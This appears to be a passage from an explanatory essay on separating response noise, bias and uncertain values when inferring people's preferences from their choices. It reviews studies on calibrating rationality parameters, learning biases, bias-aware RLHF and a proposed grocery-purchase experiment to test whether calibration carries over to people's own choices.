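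If people fail to choose the best option when they know its value, some of the inconsistency in surveys about their own values is probably response noise. An investigator who attributed all of it to uncertain or conflicting values would overstate their effect. To estimate how much is response noise, the investigator would need a version of the survey that assigns values to the features but keeps the same layout and number of features.

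### Noise that stays with the person

An investigator may not need the exact noise parameter to carry over if people who are noisier than average in one task are also noisier in another. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, looked at this across different ways of asking about gambles. Participants chose between gambles, named selling prices for them, and said how high the chance of a prize would have to be for them to give up a sum of money they already had.

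For each procedure, Collins and James estimated how averse people were to risk and how randomly they answered. The randomness estimates were correlated across procedures, but the risk aversion estimates were not. Someone who seemed cautious when naming prices might therefore seem bold when naming chances. An investigator might expect the opposite pattern, since risk aversion is supposed to be a stable preference and randomness is supposed to be noise.

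The result supports applying noise estimates from one way of asking to another, as does the partial carry-over of noise between two of Eckstein and colleagues' learning games. But participants followed their own attitudes to risk throughout, so the study does not compare assigned values with people's own. The correlation also concerns only how people rank relative to one another, so every calibrated noise estimate could still be wrong for their own affairs.

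Collins and James warn that consistency can be a misleading measure of rationality. By some of their checks, people who made more errors within a procedure were more consistent across procedures, because their errors happened to push their answers in compatible directions.

### Reasons for a higher β outside the laboratory

People may also make fewer mistakes when they pursue their own values, and the best supported reason is practice. A regular shopper no longer has to work out what the labels on eggs mean, whereas a participant in a calibration experiment may have learned the rules ten minutes earlier. Oprea cites several studies in which the Allais paradox, the misweighting of probabilities and the avoidance of small risks declined or disappeared with experience. A bias parameter estimated from a single session of unfamiliar gambles could therefore be too large for someone who makes similar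 decisions every week.

The evidence on higher stakes is mixed. Oprea tested 113 students with payments five times as large, and the students overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones less than the online participants did, in both lotteries and mirrors. But the students had also received more training and may have been better at mathematics, so the higher payments may not explain the difference. Drichoutis and colleagues found that people priced more valuable cards better, but found no benefit from making the payment real. In the card puzzle that Gneezy describes, even stakes of several months' salary did not significantly improve people's performance.

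Outside the laboratory, people can also take care in ways that a short experiment doesn't allow, however much it pays. A woman choosing a flat can visit twice, ask a friend to read the lease and sleep on the decision. She can also skip a confusing listing, while a participant usually has to answer every question. These options should reduce response noise, though none of the experiments above measured by how much.

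The normal model from earlier can combine these effects with preference noise. Suppose calibration again puts a woman's response noise at σ = 1, and practice and care halve this to 0.5 when she chooses groceries or a flat. She knows her taste in eggs well (τ = 0.3) but is unsure how much she values a garden (τ = 2).

| Choice, with a true difference of 1 | Picks the better option | Difference inferred with the calibrated σ |
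|---|---|---|
| Assigned reward | 84% | 1.0 |
| Eggs | 96% | 1.7 |
| Flat with a garden | 69% | 0.5 |

With the same calibrated parameter, an investigator would overestimate how much she cares about eggs and underestimate how much she cares about gardens. The two errors would cancel if τ were about 0.87, but there is no reason to expect that value in general. The investigator should therefore not apply one correction to all of her choices. Familiar, repeated purchases need a higher β than the calibration gives, and rare decisions about unfamiliar things may need a lower one.

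### Sorting the errors

For each type of error, the table shows how strongly the evidence supports using a parameter estimated on an assigned task to correct for that error in people's choices about their own values.

| Source of error | Does the evidence support transfer? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Partly, if the format stays the same | The price range changed errors in pricing a card of known value, and the way of asking changed how people ranked gambles |
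| Arithmetic | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Sums work the same way whatever the goal, but easier sums barely changed the results with Oprea's mirrors |
| Planning | Between similar assigned tasks, but untested for own values | A fitted β helped Ghosal and colleagues infer a new reward on the same grid |
| Self-knowledge | No | Bids for tokens gave almost no hint of the gap between hypothetical and real bids for a dolphin |
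| Self-image | Not from neutral tasks, though perhaps from tasks that give people a stake | An added zero reduced giving when people could keep the money, but not when both options were donations to the same charity |
| Conflict | No, except for choices of a plainly worse option | Students often changed their answers to hard questions but rarely to easy ones |
| Change | No | A fixed assigned reward gives no information about how a person's tastes will develop |

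## Estimating rationality without an assigned reward

To correct for errors that come from uncertain, conflicting or changing values, an investigator has to estimate noise and bias from choices people make for themselves, without knowing in advance which choices are right.

### Inferring reward and rationality together

An investigator who doesn't know β can treat it as a second unknown. Jeon and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem to the reward at a given β. The joint version gives a prior probability to every combination of a reward function r and a noise parameter β, then updates:

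P(r, β | choices) ∝ P(r) P(β) Π P(cᵢ | r, β)

The product runs over the person's choices. Adding up the results over all values of β gives the probability of each reward function.

Suppose the investigator knows that a garden changes a flat's value to the woman by 1, but not whether it raises or lowers it, and considers β = 1.10 and β = 2.94 equally likely. The woman chooses the flat with the garden in three pairs out of four. An investigator certain of the higher β would be 99.7% sure that she likes gardens, and one who knew the correct β of 1.10 would be 90% sure. Averaging over both values gives 93%. Her one inconsistent choice raises the probability of the lower β from 50% to 73% and removes most of the overconfidence.

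This works only because the investigator knew the size of the difference. Otherwise, her choices would again reveal only the product of β and the difference.

Joint inference can also estimate biases if the investigator has a list of candidates, but if the list omits the actual bias, the investigator can misjudge what the person values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting to need two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An investigator whose list contains only short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

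A biased person's behaviour can be more informative than a rational person's if the list of possible biases includes the right one. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are worth, while an optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, showing which reward is larger.

Some biases are hard to measure even when the reward is known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who lost 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Each driver had a habit of noticing or overlooking each type of object. The researchers estimated these habits from 125 trips per driver, and their estimates were more accurate for cones than for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended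 to watch for parked cars whatever their habits. A bias that goes undetected in a high-stakes calibration could therefore still affect choices where the person has less to lose.

### Behaviour alone fits any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of data would remove the need for a list. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. If a planner can be any rule, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour.

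Suppose a man always takes the lift. He may prefer the lift and choose well. He may prefer the stairs and reliably choose against that preference. Or he may not care, and take the lift out of habit. Watching him in other buildings won't show which is true, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever he does there.

Scientists often handle this type of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its planner and reward together. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can generate it, so its program cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. But a few extra lines turn that description into an absurd explanation, in which the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. The absurd explanation is therefore about as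 simple as any can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account will be longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the size of each bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine.

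The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition. People infer each other's wants every day and often agree, so the proof doesn't imply that doing so is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as sensible behaviour. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Seeing how she plays when she knows his cards would show which she wants, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

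Calibration relies on an assumption of this kind too, namely that a person's planner treats health or friendship as it treats points.

### Learning biases from simulated people

Shah and colleagues tried to find out which assumptions are enough in practice. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents planned routes across a grid, rather than choosing a bias from a list. Seven squares on the grid carried rewards or penalties. The agents were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or time-inconsistent in one of two ways, and each type came with and without Boltzmann noise.

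In one version, the network learned from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000, which is calibration with a very flexible model. The other version had no known rewards. The researchers first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the biased agents' behaviour. The table shows the share of the achievable reward a system would collect by acting on the inferred reward, averaged over all twelve types of agent.

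| Method | Share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learn the biases from known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from an optimal agent | 85–86% |
| Learn the biases with neither aid | −4% to 3% |

Assuming that agents are close to optimal was therefore almost as useful as knowing thousands of rewards. Without either the assumption or the known rewards, the method failed, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

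Because the network planned imperfectly, it recovered only about 87% of the achievable reward for an optimal agent, while an exact planning method recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems right for agents without noise, but the exact method averaged only 72% over all twelve agent types because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones.

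Both versions also require an agent to plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect real people to have different biases in different tasks. It is also doubtful that people act near-optimally for their own values. A woman who always overrates gardens when choosing a flat would look nearly optimal for a reward that values gardens more than she does. The experiments involved no people, and no one could supply 8,000 demonstrations of how they choose a flat.

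### A noise parameter for each answer

A less ambitious repair is to keep the Boltzmann rule but let β vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each answer its own value:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

A language model judge estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the answer. θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.95 when D is 0.2 and 0.05 when D is 0.8.

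The judge rates the answer as well as the question. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. The method gives this answer a low β and the correct answer a high one, so a system can still learn from the people who got it right.

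Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and one with about 29,000. For each question, they paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated human feedback that usually favored the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained language models on this feedback. On the larger set, the model answered 67.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% after training with a fixed β. On the smaller set, it scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8 points, but this difference was not statistically significant with 21 test questions.

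Using the same fixed β for everyone fails because it only rescales the inferred rewards. When several people answer the same question, the Boltzmann rule favours the answer whose supporters have the larger total β. If three people with a β of 0.1 each give the same biased answer and one person with a β of 0.9 gives the correct answer, the correct answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. If everyone is assigned the same β, the biased answer wins by three to one, whatever the value of β.

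The method's accuracy depends on how well the judge detects each type of bias. On the larger set, the judge detected 21 types more than 85% of the time, and for these the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where the judge did little better than chance, the gain was at most 1 point.

All these questions have right answers, as an assigned task does. The researchers also used right answers to choose k and θ and, through 20 labelled examples per bias, to correct the judge on the larger set, so they replaced calibration on an assigned reward with calibration on questions whose answers they knew. A choice between a garden and a short commute has no comparable right answer for the judge to recognise. The judge might spot an excuse, such as the zero added to a donation, but it might also mistake a love of gardens for a bias. Horter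 and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

Earlier work adjusts the rationality parameter β using signs of difficulty, such as how long a person spends on a question. This seems better suited to cases where people's values are unclear, because it doesn't require a right answer. However, a person may answer slowly because they are careful, not because they are unsure.

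### Testing for bias by intervening

An investigator can also change what happens to a person and see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may be necessary. In its model, a user repeatedly picks from options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose a man tries the restaurants in his town and remembers half of his bad meals as good. A restaurant where 40% of meals are good then seems to him to serve good meals 70% of the time. A man with an accurate memory, in a town where the restaurants really were as good as the first man remembers, would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer could never tell the two men apart by watching them. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices were right half the time.

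Confirmation bias works differently, because the man would ignore a bad meal more readily the better he expected it to be. He could get stuck at a poor restaurant permanently. In one simulation of 1,000 choices, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones. Making one option fail repeatedly can expose this bias, since a biased user keeps going back to it after an unbiased one would have given up. In simulations with equal numbers of both types, an observer could identify a user's type about 95% of the time after 16 rounds if users had to pick the failing option, or after 27 if they chose freely.

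The test doesn't work for every bias. If a man never remembers a bad meal as good but forgets some of the good ones, a series of bad meals affects him as it would anyone else. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

They have not tried the test on people, and they expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users or drive them away. They also say nobody should fabricate outcomes. A man who keeps going back may be right about the restaurant, and even a correct diagnosis of bias would not show how much he likes the food.

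Honest interventions are possible with people's own values. The woman choosing a flat could spend a week in one with a garden. An investigator could also change an irrelevant detail, as Exley and Kessler did with their extra zero. If her choice changes, the investigator learns, without assigning a reward, that the detail must have influenced her, but still does not know which of her two choices is closer to what she wants.

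### People who are still learning what they want

Some apparent errors happen because people are still finding out what they like, and these errors fade. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer solely from the choices of someone who is still learning, such as a film viewer trying out genres.

They first assume only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by predicting that the best option is the one the viewer picked last. But the observer cannot learn how much better that option is than the others. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally.

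The second model assumes that the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, using reward estimates that converge to the true rewards. The observer can then infer from the viewer's mistakes how close the other options are to the best one. With two options, if p is the share of choices that went to the first, the observer can estimate the difference in reward as ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. If the viewer learns fast enough, the average error of this estimate shrinks towards zero.

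Convergence can be slow, because the early choices stay in the average. Suppose a short commute is worth 1 to a woman with a β of 2.94, but she does not know this for her first 20 choices and picks at random. After 40 choices in total, the estimated difference is about 0.33, and after 400 it is still 0.87. An observer who knew when she had learned could discard the early choices.

The formula needs β as an input, so this method does not replace calibration. The method also assumes that people make no lasting mistakes. If the woman gives up on gardens after one wet summer, neither her estimate nor the observer's will ever reach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know every option's value exactly, which real people do not. The paper is entirely theoretical.

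### Anchors within a person's own values

Even without an assigned reward, a researcher can be fairly sure of some of a person's preferences. For example, almost everyone would rather pay less for the same flat. How often people choose the more expensive of two identical flats is therefore a measure of their response noise, except for the few who vary their answers on purpose.

Rent also provides a scale. Suppose the woman takes a garden flat 75% of the time when it costs $60 a month more than a similar flat without one, half the time when it costs $100 more, and a quarter of the time when it costs $140 more. The garden is then worth about $100 a month to her. In the normal model, the total noise in these choices has a standard deviation of about $59. If she picks the cheaper of two identical flats 90% of the time when the rents differ by $40, her response noise is about $31. Because variances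 add, the preference noise is

τ = √(59² − 31²) ≈ $50

This separates her values from both types of noise without an assigned reward. It works only if a dollar of rent always matters equally to her and her response noise is the same in both types of question. The second condition is doubtful, because comparing two rents is easier than weighing a garden against money. If the harder comparison causes extra slips, the method will count them as preference noise.

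Repeating a question shows how consistent a person is. If she gives the same answer twice in 62.5% of pairs, and her answers are independent, she must be choosing one of the options 75% of the time. The investigator doesn't need to know which option is better. But people remember their answers, so the repeats may not be independent. Also, a mistake she makes every time will look like a firm preference. The rent method has the same weakness. If she overrates gardens by $40 in every choice, the estimated value of a garden will be $100 when it is really worth $60 to her.

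To catch lasting mistakes, an investigator needs information from outside the original choices, such as what the person thinks after visiting the flats, hearing the arguments or living with the decision. The investigator could treat these later judgements as correct and count earlier departures from them as errors. That is reasonable when the person says she misread the rent, but less secure when the judgement concerns values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. Reflection can also give a person time to find better excuses. An investigator who uses reflective judgements should therefore collect them more than once and check whether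 the noise and bias estimates depend on which judgements count as correct.

### A direct test of transfer

These methods make it possible to test transfer directly. Suppose a few hundred people choose between pairs of groceries. Some pairs contain eggs, which they know well, and others contain ready meals with unfamiliar carbon labels. Each person chooses once for themselves and once with assigned values, in random order and on different days. In each session, one randomly drawn choice counts for real. When people choose for themselves, they buy the product they chose. In the assigned version, a card lists the dollar value of every feature, and they earn the value of the chosen product minus its price.

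The questions must be equally hard whether participants use their own values or assigned ones, which is difficult to arrange because nobody knows people's own values in advance. One solution is to estimate each person's values from how their choices change with price, and print those values on another participant's card. The second participant then answers the same questions with the same differences in value, apart from errors in the estimates.

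Cerroni and colleagues used a similar design, with tokens and lasagnes, but to compare auctions with choices. A test of transfer would estimate each person's noise in both tasks and make the following comparisons.

| Comparison | For transfer | Against transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, measured in dollars | About the same in both versions | Clearly different |
| Differences between people | People who are noisy with cards are also noisy with their own purchases | Little correlation, although each measure is stable when repeated |
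| The same product at two prices | Equal error rates | Different error rates |
| New choices about own values | Noise fitted to the cards predicts them about as well as noise fitted to the person's earlier purchases | It predicts them clearly worse |

The predictions have to use the same fixed weight for a dollar in both versions. Otherwise, a model with the wrong noise parameter could rescale the values of the features and still predict well.

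If people made equally many errors with identical products but were noisier about ready meals when choosing for themselves, that would suggest preference noise. If they were less noisy about eggs than predicted from the cards, practice would be a likely reason. If the estimates correlated highly across people but differed on average, calibration could identify the noisier people, but its numbers would need correcting before use.

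The researchers should decide in advance how much loss of accuracy they would accept, because a small study could easily miss a real difference. If one person makes 100 choices at a true rate of 75%, the estimate of β times the difference in value would be 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. That is precise enough to rule out 2.94 for that person, but not to detect a modest change.

Even a clear success would apply only to noise in purchases like these. A participant who consistently misjudges how much she will enjoy a ready meal could pass every comparison in the table. The researchers could supply the meals for a month and repeat the test. If the prices she would pay changed a lot, she may have misjudged the meals at first, or eating them for a month may have changed her taste.
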